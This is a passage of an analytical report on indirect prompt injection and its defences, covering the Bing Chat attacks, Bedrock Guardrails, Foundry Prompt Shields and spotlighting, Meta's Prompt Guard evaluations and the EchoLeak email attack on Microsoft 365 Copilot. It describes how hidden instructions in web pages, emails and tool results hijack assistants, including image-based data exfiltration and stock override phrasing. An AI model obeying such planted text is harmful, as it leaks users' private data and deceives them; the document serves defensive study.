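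Missing filters explain only part of what happened, since the model could have ignored the jailbreak. Abdelnabi told CyberWire that the attacks worked much better on GPT-4 in Bing than on the older model in the mock applications. A model that is better at following long instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. In March 2023, OpenAI published a chat format that labels the source of each piece of text, and its developers wrote that this could help to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. Ye and colleagues later found that labels alone were not enough.

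### The dilemma of the filter model

*Not what you've signed up for* raises a difficulty with using a filter to remove instructions from retrieved text before the main model reads it. The filter has to understand a passage to judge whether it is an instruction, and the models that understand text best are also trained to follow instructions. An attacker could therefore write instructions for the filter as well as the chatbot. A simpler model without that training would be harder to steer, but it might not recognise an attack in disguised text.

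The researchers had seen a version of the second problem when Bing Chat followed an encoded instruction on one of their test pages, although it did so only because the page also included an instruction to decode it. To a simple filter, the encoded instruction would be a meaningless string. A capable filter might decode it, but if it did so because of the instruction on the page, it would already be obeying the page. The researchers expected later models to decode such text without being told, which would help a capable filter but widen the gap between a simple filter and the model it protects.

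The dilemma is real but less strict than it sounds. A classifier that can only return a score can't send an email or take on a character, however persuasive the text it reads. An attacker can at most make it return a wrong score, which can still let the text through but is a much smaller problem than a second hijacked assistant. Developers can also use one filter of each kind, so that an attack has to fool both, though this takes more computing and causes more false alarms.

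Chang and colleagues' results on encoded jailbreaks are better evidence that simple filters are weak. The jailbreaks were in users' prompts, but encoded text is just as hard for a filter to read on a web page.

Another proposal in the paper is a supervising model meant to detect attacks without processing the retrieved text. It might flag requests for passwords from the chatbot. It would probably miss a false summary, because checking a summary requires processing the page, which would expose the supervisor to the same instructions as the chatbot.

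The group had become more pessimistic by the 2023 Black Hat security conference. The paper had called a foolproof solution hard to imagine, but the conference slides by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, *Compromising LLMs* (2023), state that "there is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation". The experiments could not establish this claim if it is taken literally. The slides also list several possible approaches, including retraining models and restricting the tools they can use, so the researchers presumably meant that no measure would remove the risk completely.

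### How Microsoft responded

The group informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) after confirming that the attacks worked on Bing. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" to protect customers and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, but didn't explain why Bing Chat obeyed the page or what the company would change. OpenAI didn't reply to Vice's request for comment.

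In August, Koltermann reported that the vulnerabilities were too complex for the companies to fix fully. The BSI had by then advised companies to assess the risk of indirect prompt injection whenever they built a language model into an application, and to have a person approve potentially critical actions, neither of which depends on a filter recognising the attack.

Microsoft's handling of a related flaw is better documented. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security blog, describes how text on a web page could make the chatbot send other information from that page to an outside server. The blog's author reported the flaw on 8 April 2023. On 15 June, Microsoft told the author it had fixed the flaw, and the old attacks no longer worked. The visible part of the fix was a rule that let Bing Chat load images only from a few trusted addresses, which blocked the route the data had taken.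 The author couldn't see whether Microsoft had changed anything else. The image rule alone does not stop the model from following an instruction on a page in some other way, such as by giving a false summary.

The post about the flaw also provides some independent support for Greshake and colleagues, because it shows a different tester controlling Bing Chat through a web page in April. It doesn't compare typed and injected jailbreaks, so it doesn't show which text the filters read.

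Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023. The February 2024 edition of its safety document still listed the same targets for its classifiers: search queries, chat prompts and generated responses (Microsoft, 2024). This is only weak evidence that the filters had stayed the same, because companies don't always describe new defences in such documents. A month later, Microsoft announced Prompt Shields for developers building their own assistants on its Azure platform, and Fortune (2024) reported that the new tools would address indirect prompt injection as well as jailbreaks.

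## Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry: which text the filter reads

Greshake and colleagues had to infer from Bing Chat's behaviour which text its filters checked, but developers who use Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry can look this up. Businesses use these cloud platforms to rent language models and build their own assistants, and both platforms offer filters for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Whether those filters check a web page depends mainly on the developer's settings, and a developer can easily end up with settings that leave web pages unchecked.

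### Bedrock's tags and the banking assistant

Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls Bedrock's filters Guardrails. One of them checks for "prompt attacks", which AWS says include jailbreaks such as DAN and attempts to override the developer's instructions. One of the filter's two versions also checks for attempts to extract the system prompt.

The developer's own instructions can look like an attack to a prompt-attack filter, a problem that rarely arises with a filter for violent text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which a bank's system prompt tells the model that it is a polite assistant who helps people with their banking. A user then tells the model that it is a chemistry expert who helps people with chemicals, and asks how to make sulfuric acid. Both texts give the model a role and a job, and the second is an attack only because a user wrote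 it and the bank wanted something else.

The bank's instructions and the user's chemistry message both give the model a role. If the filter read them as one text, it would either flag every request because of the bank's instructions or miss the user's attack. AWS therefore asks developers to put tags around the user's message, so that the filter checks that message and skips the bank's instructions.

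These tags are more dependable than the role tags that Ye and colleagues studied. A model may give little weight to a role tag, but the Guardrails tags determine which text the filter receives, however that text is worded. An attacker could still try to forge a tag, so AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends making it unpredictable by including a new random string in every request's tag.

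### What the filter skips

The simplest way to use a model on Bedrock is the InvokeModel call, which sends a prompt and returns an answer. If the prompt contains no tags, most Guardrails filters check all of it, but the prompt-attack filter checks none. A developer who switches on every filter but forgets the tags will therefore have a working insult filter but no protection against jailbreaks, and testing the system with an insult would not reveal the mistake.

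If the prompt does contain tags, Guardrails skip everything outside them. AWS describes a prompt that combines a system prompt, search results from trusted documentation and a user's question, and suggests that the developer may need to check only the question. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives similar advice about search results but omits the word "trusted", so a developer who follows it could leave untrusted search results unchecked.

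Suppose the bank's assistant searches help pages that only a few employees can edit, so it is reasonable for the filter to skip them. The bank later adds its customer forum to the search, and somebody posts a message there telling the assistant to take on a different role. When another customer asks about a fee, the search returns that post. The filter checks only the customer's question and finds nothing wrong, then the model receives the question and the post together. If the attacker had typed the same message into the chat, the filter would have checked it.

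The bank may trust its forum because it owns the website and knows the moderators, but that doesn't make the posts safe. Company wikis, support tickets and shared folders have the same problem.

AWS also suggests leaving the conversation history out of the check, because Guardrails may have checked it already. This works for a user's earlier messages if the developer tagged them at the time. But if the filter skipped a retrieved page in the first turn and the software keeps that page in the history, the filter will skip it in every later turn too.

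A developer can put tags around the search results too. The filter should then catch some familiar jailbreak phrasing, but it may miss other attacks. AWS defines all three of its attack types as things that users write, and many indirect injections would be harmless if a user wrote them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. A bank's customer might reasonably type that, but it could be theft if it appears in a document that the assistant is summarising. A filter can distinguish the two cases only if it has information about where the text came from.

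### Tool results in the Converse API

Bedrock also has an interface for conversations, the Converse API. The guardrail checks all the text in the messages sent through it unless the developer marks particular passages. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that the guardrail will then skip the rest. The same page describes a word filter that still checks unmarked text, so developers should test each filter they depend on.

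They can get some help from a log that Bedrock returns on request, which includes the number of characters the guardrail checked. In AWS's example, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, so c in the earlier formula would be about 54%.

When an agent calls a tool, the guardrail attached to the Converse call doesn't check the tool's results, its description or the arguments the model sends to it. This applies to every Guardrails filter, including the one for prompt attacks. If an agent fetches a web page with a tool, the guardrail checks the user's request and the final answer but not the page. It would check the same page if the developer's software pasted it into a message as ordinary text.

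This resembles the arrangement that Greshake and colleagues inferred for Bing Chat, except that AWS discloses it. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that external data can influence an agent before the guardrail can evaluate that data. The article recommends extra checks on incoming data, each tool call and each tool's result, and says that web search results need strict filtering.

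The article's sample code labels tool results as output when it sends them to Guardrails, so Guardrails apply the developer's output policies. But AWS's instructions for creating a prompt-attack filter through code include settings only for input. A developer who copied the sample would probably get a check for insults and personal data in a web page, but none for jailbreaks. Labelling the results as input should fix this.

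AWS has also added a way to check any text at any point, including after a tool returns its result. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that this service returns a score between 0 and 1 and blocks nothing, so the developer has to choose a threshold and decide what happens above it. The developer also has to label who produced the text, and AWS's *Concepts* lists only system, user and assistant, so a web page has to go under a label that doesn't fit it.

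AWS deliberately leaves much of this work to its customers. Its *Prompt injection security* makes AWS responsible for its infrastructure and customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, as they are for SQL injection in their databases. This division is defensible because only the developer knows which sources an application uses, but the comparison with SQL injection is less fair, since customers have no equivalent fix for prompt injection.

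### Foundry's separate shields for users and documents

Microsoft released Prompt Shields in November 2023 as a filter for users' messages, under the name "jailbreak risk detection". In March 2024, it announced a second shield for indirect attacks. Foundry still has both, and a developer can switch each one on or off.

Both shields look for the four classes of jailbreak phrasing described earlier. Microsoft lists six more classes for documents alone:

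| Class in the document shield only | What the hidden commands try to do |
|---|---|
| Manipulated content | Falsify, hide or promote information |
| Access to systems | Create a back door or gain extra permissions |
| Information gathering | Steal, change or delete data |
| Availability | Make the assistant useless or wrong |
| Fraud | Obtain money or passwords, or act without the user's permission |
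| Malware | Spread malicious links or software |

Most of these describe the purpose of a command rather than a style of writing. They cover several things Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat do, such as promoting a fake gift card and summarising search results wrongly. The document shield can treat a request for money as suspicious because the request is known to come from a document. But many honest documents also contain commands. A manual for database administrators may explain how to delete records, and the shield has to recognise that those instructions are meant for a person. Hines and colleagues point out that models, too, sometimes get this wrong and carry out instructions written for human readers.

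Microsoft checks the latest user message with the user shield and passages marked as documents with the document shield. If a developer's software puts a web page into a prompt, the developer must mark the page with a special pair of tags. Without the tags, the page looks like part of the user's message. The user shield might then catch a DAN prompt in it, but probably not a request to publish a false announcement on the company blog.

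Foundry offers more than the Converse API does for filtering external content that agents receive from tools. Developers can place filters at four points: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The document shield can check the tool's response before the agent stores it. According to Microsoft, the shield checks everything the tool returned, and the agent stops immediately if the shield finds an attack.

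Checks on tool calls and responses are still in preview, Microsoft's term for features it has not finished testing with customers. They work only for agents built in Foundry's own service, and only with certain tools, including Microsoft's Bing and SharePoint search tools and its browser-control tool. Switching on the checks has no effect on an agent's use of other tools.

For a model that a developer uses directly, each shield can block attacks or only report them, which Microsoft calls annotation. Annotation lets a developer count false alarms before they affect users. Microsoft doesn't offer this option for agents, so the developer has to either accept blocking or leave the shield off.

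### Which checks are on by default

Many developers never change the defaults, so the defaults have a large effect on what filters check. Microsoft's current list of default Foundry filters for text models includes one for jailbreaks in users' prompts but not the document shield.

Microsoft's older guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, listed both shields as on. A later version, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, listed the document shield as off and said that it requires developers to mark their documents. That requirement may explain the change, since the shield could do little for developers who hadn't marked anything.

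An agent uses the filters of its underlying model until the developer gives it its own set, which replaces the model's filters completely. If the developer adds a set that checks for violence but forgets to include the document shield, the agent loses the shield even if the model had it.

| Text | Prompt-attack check on Bedrock | Prompt-attack check on Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | InvokeModel: only if tagged. Converse: yes, unless the developer has marked only other text | On by default |
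| Web page placed in the prompt | Same rules as for the user's message | Document shield, if the developer switches it on and marks the page |
| Web page returned by an agent's tool | Not by the guardrail on a Converse call; needs a separate check | Document shield, if switched on at that point and available for the tool |

The table shows only where checks run, and a filter can still miss an attack in a page it checks. Microsoft trains its classifier on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it, but describes it as a probabilistic defence, meaning it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds without guaranteeing to stop any particular one.

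### Spotlighting

Foundry has another optional defence against attacks in documents, called spotlighting. It changes how external content looks to the model but doesn't block it, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text that looks this way. Spotlighting addresses the third question from the first section, whether the model obeys.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in 2024. The simplest, delimiting, puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space. The third version encodes the whole document, for example in base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can still read the encoded text, which looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

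The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing variations of one attack, which told the model to forget its task and answer with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned the task completely, so a summary that merely mentioned the keyword did not.

With no defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, but adding delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. On the same task, datamarking lowered the rate to 1.0% for GPT-4.

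Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them sharply because the model made mistakes when it decoded the text. GPT-4 did about as well with encoding as without it on most tests, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models. That ruled out many models in 2024, but many more are capable enough now.

An attacker who knows the marker could imitate it, so the researchers advised against plain delimiters and suggested choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters and the software chooses each from N possibilities, the chance of guessing it is

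1 / Nᵏ.

If a marker has five random characters with 20 possibilities for each, an attacker has a one in 3.2 million chance of guessing it. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the model can still follow an instruction in text that it correctly recognises as a document.

These results are a poor guide to how well spotlighting would work against a determined attacker today, because the models are obsolete and the attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The researchers designed the method to show the model where text came from, but said they did not clearly understand why it worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version of datamarking on Google's model and found instead that it worked mainly because the inserted markers broke up the phrases that normally trigger the model, so the model no longer treated them as instructions.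 If that is right, datamarking depends more on the wording of the attack than its designers intended, and may protect some kinds of text much less than others.

Foundry uses the base64 version. Microsoft announced it at its Build conference in 2025, according to ESG's *AI Content Safety Controls for Azure AI Foundry*, and still lists it as a preview. It is off by default and isn't available for agents, which can do the most damage if they obey a document.

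Microsoft doesn't charge for spotlighting, but customers pay for the longer text it produces. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, which makes a document a third longer, and the number of tokens usually grows by more than that because models represent common words as single tokens. A large document may no longer fit in the context window. The model also occasionally tells users that the document was in base64, which confuses them.

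### The case for checking only some text

False alarms are the best reason to leave some text unchecked. The banking example shows why a filter shouldn't treat the developer's instructions as an attack, and the database manual shows that documents can cause the same problem. For an agent, one false alarm can end a whole task. For example, if a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and an agent reads 50 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. A company whose agent stopped that often would soon switch the filter off.

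Checking more text also costs more, because AWS charges by the amount of text and the number of safeguards, according to its *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). If a user asks a 1,000-character question and the software adds 49,000 characters of search results, checking everything costs about 50 times as much as checking only the question.

Filtering adds little delay for a chatbot, but the delay can add up for an agent. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which filters run. If an agent uses ten tools one after another, with checks on the input, the output, and every tool call and response, the 22 checks add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. That seems tolerable for a task that takes minutes, so delay is a weaker argument against these checks than false alarms are.

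These savings weaken security if the developer doesn't filter text that strangers can write. The user's question is short and cheap to check, but in many applications the user is an employee with no reason to attack. AWS calls user inputs the primary attack vector for agents, which is questionable for an agent that receives one sentence from its user and then reads a hundred web pages.

Developers can check external content along with the user's message and skip their own instructions, which outsiders can't change. AWS suggests quick fixed rules for some checks and a full classifier for others, which reduces the cost. A company could also check each document in its search index once and repeat the check only when the document or the filter changes.

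In large organisations, the person who decides which text the filter skips may not be responsible for security. A programmer who leaves out a tag can remove a check without anyone noticing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announced a partial remedy that lets a security team apply one guardrail to every Bedrock account in the organisation.

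The team then chooses between "Selective" checking, which follows the programmers' tags, and "Comprehensive" checking, which ignores them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends Comprehensive as "the safer default" for teams that don't want to rely on others to tag text correctly. But the sample policy in AWS's instructions uses Selective, so a team that copies it will let the programmers decide which text is checked. AWS describes both settings as controls for system prompts and user prompts, and even Comprehensive may not cover the results of an agent's tools.

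## Meta's Prompt Guard: different rules for users and for documents

Microsoft checks users' messages and documents with two separate shields. Meta's Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, uses one classifier for both, and developers who use it apply a stricter rule to documents. Anyone can download it, so outside researchers have tested it in detail. In 2025, Meta replaced it with a version that lacks the label that the stricter rule relied on.

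### Three labels and two rules

Prompt Guard is a small language model that Meta trained to classify text. It has about 280 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can run before every call to a chatbot without specialised hardware. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the training data included harmless web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks, along with injections that Meta generated itself.

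The classifier estimates the probability of three labels for each text: "jailbreak", "injection" and "benign". "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's safety training. "Injection" is broader and covers commands that seem out of place, or instructions addressed to a language model. Meta's example of an injection is a polite request to recommend one product over all others.

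Meta suggests a different score for each channel:

user score = P(jailbreak)

document score = P(injection) + P(jailbreak)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the document score is simply 1 − P(benign).

People use an assistant by giving it commands, and Meta thinks developers will usually want to allow this. A shopper may have good reasons to ask for one brand over others. The same request on a web page is suspicious, because Meta expects third-party content to contain nothing that looks like a prompt. Injections in documents also carry more risk, since they can harm the user. A stricter rule for documents should therefore cause few extra false alarms and prevent more serious harm.

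Familiar jailbreak phrasing counts toward the score under both rules. Meta notes that an injected text "can, and often will, use a direct jailbreaking technique", in which case the classifier labels it a jailbreak. Since the document score includes the jailbreak probability, it is never lower than the user score for the same passage. If the filter blocks a DAN prompt in the chat, it will also block that prompt in a document at the same threshold, as long as the filter is run on the document. Surrounding text can change the score, so this is certain only for identical passages.

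Some evidence supports Meta's "often". In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,387 injections on public websites and found jailbreak-style language in 43% of them. However, they found the candidates by searching for almost 4,000 known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. This search misses injections that don't use those phrases, so the true share is probably lower.

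Meta's expectation about documents is harder to defend. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++* that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to detect injections, it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. These pages were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, so they may not be typical of the web. Still, GPT-6 Astra had trouble telling ordinary instructions from hostile ones, even though it is far more capable than Prompt Guard.

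### What the 2024 tests measured

Meta tested the first version on five sets of examples:

| Test set | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks similar to the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections similar to the training data | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks in English | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks in eight languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
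| Indirect injections from another source | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. It doesn't depend on the threshold.

Meta acknowledged that the near-perfect results on familiar material don't show how the filter would perform in a new application. On the unfamiliar sets, which are more informative, Prompt Guard detected 97.5% of jailbreaks and 71.4% of indirect injections. These two figures are not strictly comparable. The indirect set contained attacks that Meta had selected as challenging, and its harmless examples were similar documents without instructions. For this set, Meta also counted either label as a detection.

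The false-alarm rates differ too. A looser threshold would raise both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate on the indirect set, so the choice of threshold explains some of the gap in detection. The AUC figures of 0.975 and 0.966 are much closer than the detection rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the language models it released at the same time, concluded that Prompt Guard "generalizes well to new distributions", but later tests were less favourable.

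### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for documents

The company assistant in the earlier example reads a million documents, 100 of them hostile. With Prompt Guard's detection rate of 71.4% and false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter flags about 71 of the hostile documents and misses 29. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are real.

The filter blocks about 140 harmless documents for every hostile one, so blocking is worthwhile only if letting a hostile document through does more than 140 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. The ratio is probably lower than that for an assistant that summarises recipes, but it may be much higher for one that can transfer money.

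Hostile pages may be even rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight per million. A detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would raise about six real alarms and 10,000 false ones per million pages. The count misses injections with unfamiliar wording and includes many instructions from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their data. An attacker would choose pages that assistants are likely to read, so the rate among pages a shopping assistant reads could be much higher.

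Chen and colleagues' data come from pages that a real browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own filter, which was not Prompt Guard, flagged about 603,000 pages, and a search for suspicious phrases added more. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three language models vote twice on each page and kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. Even if the filter had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its flags would have been real. The vote may have rejected some genuine attacks, but most of the filter's flags were clearly false alarms.

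Long documents add another difficulty, because Prompt Guard can read only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into pieces and scanning them in parallel. For a second illustration, suppose a harmless document has 20 pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that the filter flags at least one piece is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

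In practice, pieces of the same document share a subject and a style, so false alarms will tend to cluster in certain documents. The true share of documents wrongly flagged would then be between 1% and 18%. If false alarms were independent, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per piece to keep that share at 1%. That requires a higher threshold, which also lets more attacks through.

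If a developer doesn't split the text, Meta's sample code drops everything after the first 512 tokens and would check only a twentieth of such a document. In the earlier formula, c would be 5%, and most attacks would get past the classifier however good it was.

### Prompt Guard 2 drops the injection label

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for the number of parameters in the main part of each network. Both classify text only as benign or malicious. Meta dropped the injection label because it had found the label's aim, detecting text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, "too broad to be useful". This explanation is believable, since many harmless documents contain instructions.

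The new version labels text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. This criterion is close to the old jailbreak label, and Meta now applies it to both user messages and documents. A developer can still set a lower threshold for documents, but the model no longer has a separate category that would cover a polite request to recommend a product.

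Meta also changed the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. Before it produces probabilities, the classifier calculates a raw score for each label, here a for benign and b for malicious. The text's "energy" is

E = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ),

so a very negative energy means that at least one raw score is very high. Meta penalised very negative energies on harmless training prompts. This discourages the classifier from becoming too confident about those particular prompts, which would be of little help with harmless text of a different kind.

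On a private set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the first version detected 21.2%, the smaller new model 88.7%, and the larger new model 97.5%. In 2024, the first version had also detected 97.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, but on a different test and with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%.

The first version's 21.2% is surprisingly low for a classifier with an AUC of 0.987 on the same private set. AUC measures performance across all thresholds, but a working filter has to use one. If a few percent of harmless prompts get very high scores, they hardly affect the AUC. But the developer has to raise the threshold above most of them to reach a 1% false-alarm rate, and many attacks then fall below it. According to Meta, the new training fixed this by making the classifier reliably give its highest scores to text that resembles known attacks.

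Meta also tested the filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle email, banking and other tasks while some of the material they read contains injections. It compared the filters at settings that made the agents 3% less useful. The larger new model prevented 81.2% of attacks, the smaller one 78.4% and the first version 67.6%. The best filter from another developer prevented 22.2%. The smaller model is also much faster than the larger one, taking 19 milliseconds to check 512 tokens instead of 92.

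Prompt Guard 2 is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call the classifier a "universal jailbreak detector" and report that Meta uses the toolkit in its own products. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, the classifier checks untrusted web content as well as users' messages.

Meta uses another component, AlignmentCheck, to detect injections without jailbreak phrasing. It uses a language model to check an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has departed from the user's goal. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives an example for each component. Prompt Guard should catch hidden text in a PDF that is written as a system message and tells the model to override its safeguards. In the other example, a travel website tells an agent that it can plan a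 holiday better if it first sends the customer's passport scans to an outside address. Meta assigns this one to AlignmentCheck alone because the request sounds like part of the task.

This division makes sense, but AlignmentCheck can react only after the agent has read the hostile text, and Chennabasappa and colleagues call it experimental. Developers also have to know that they need it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells them to switch to the new version as a direct replacement in all uses, but a developer who relied on the old version's injection label to check documents would lose part of that protection. The old version is still available, and Meta's page for it has listed about 4.5 million downloads, so the choice may affect many applications.

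### How the two versions did in later tests

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, testing 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls supplied with two agent benchmarks, without using a model, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls and labelled any result that changed as injected. For the first Prompt Guard, Liu used Meta's document rule, which adds the injection and jailbreak probabilities.

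The two benchmarks were AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu put the τ-bench attacks in product names. Liu also used BIPIA, an older set of injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Result | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | 31.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | 53.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
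| AgentDojo injections detected | 9.5% | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| τ-bench injections detected | 2.9% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| BIPIA injections detected | 36.0% | 10.4% | 31.7% |

The top two rows use each filter's default threshold, and the detection rates use a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on the same material.

An agent using the first version would have failed more than half its AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. Tool results are mostly records, lists and short confirmations, which look very unlike the documents in Meta's 2024 test. At a false-alarm rate of 31.9%, the million documents in the first illustration would produce about 319,000 false alarms instead of 9,999. Detection was also far worse than Meta's 71.4% at the same 1% false-alarm rate. These results strongly support Meta's decision to change the filter.

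Removing the injection label may have weakened detection of some BIPIA attacks. Many of these attacks ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task or to answer in a different way, without claiming to override anything. The first version detected 39% of the attacks with unrelated tasks, more than any other detector in Liu's breakdown except one whose developers had trained it on BIPIA material. The injection label may have helped it detect some quiet instructions that the larger new model misses. But the smaller new model also lacks the label and did nearly as well as the first version on BIPIA overall, so the label can't fully explain the difference.

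Liu's explanation is that detectors work best on text with the same form as their training examples. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on injections in documents and tool responses, caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that could be checked. These results suggest that a detector designed for documents can work well, and that Meta's injection label may have failed partly because of its training data. However, Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of injections on BIPIA, so instructions that don't stand out in ordinary documents remain hard to detect, even for a specialised detector.

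Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested Prompt Guard 2 on 105,000 texts. The filter detected 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. This is a better comparison between the two kinds of attack than Meta's 2024 figures, because Fomin used the same harmless texts for both. The gap between the two detection rates was much smaller than the gap between Meta's two figures.

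Both rates are far below the 97.5% that Meta reported. Fomin's lower false-alarm rate accounts for some of the difference, and some of the jailbreaks used role-play, which may not count as an explicit override under Meta's definition. Fomin's own detector, which used a language model's internal activity, caught 53.1% of indirect injections but raised false alarms on 3.7% of harmless texts. Fomin reports that it still did better on these attacks at equal false-alarm rates.

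Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard, which means training it further on examples from the developer's own application. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that stay inactive until triggered, shows that this can help but can also go wrong. Before fine-tuning, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 13.6% of attacks and falsely flagged 0.08% of harmless texts. Its AUC was 0.93, so it usually scored attacks above harmless text, but the default threshold was too high to catch most of them. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap in detection.

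On Wikipedia articles, however, the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 47% as the detection rate increased, while it never exceeded 3% on text from any other source. The classifier may have learned to treat some feature of Wikipedia articles as a sign of an attack. An average across all sources would partly hide the increase, so developers who fine-tune the filter should measure false alarms separately for each kind of document their application reads.

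These tests all used fixed attacks, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Meta warned in 2024 that releasing Prompt Guard openly would let attackers design text to mislead it. Attackers can download the same classifier the defender uses and test each new wording on it before using it.

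## EchoLeak and the hostile web pages of 2026: attacks on live products

The tests of Prompt Guard used attacks from prepared collections. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, which thousands of businesses were already using. They showed that one email could make it leak confidential data, and they named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no victims. In 2026, several groups searched the public web for hostile instructions and found thousands, but little evidence that they had caused harm.

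### How one email could leak data without a click

Microsoft offers Copilot inside Outlook, Teams and its Office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and puts whatever seems relevant in the context window. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email its employees, and Copilot may later retrieve those emails along with the company's own files.

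Ravia (2025), writing for the discoverers, describes how an attacker could use this in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker emails instructions to an employee. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question and the search returns that email. The model then reads the email alongside the employee's private material, follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, and the request sends the most sensitive information in the context to the attacker's server.

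"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still required the victim to use Copilot, and Copilot's search had to return the attacker's email. This was not much of an obstacle in Aim's demonstration, where the email came up in response to questions on various topics.

The attack could leak anything Copilot had loaded into its context for that conversation, including the chat history, the files and messages it had fetched, and details such as the user's name and organisation. It did not let an attacker browse the company's other files. But Copilot loads material relevant to the employee's question, so a question about a confidential project would tend to bring in confidential documents.

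Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Aim's post, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combine access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, as did the Bing Chat image flaw of 2023. Ravia therefore goes too far in calling EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. Ravia is more convincing in the narrower claim that earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source, or could take only limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

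### The protections Copilot already had

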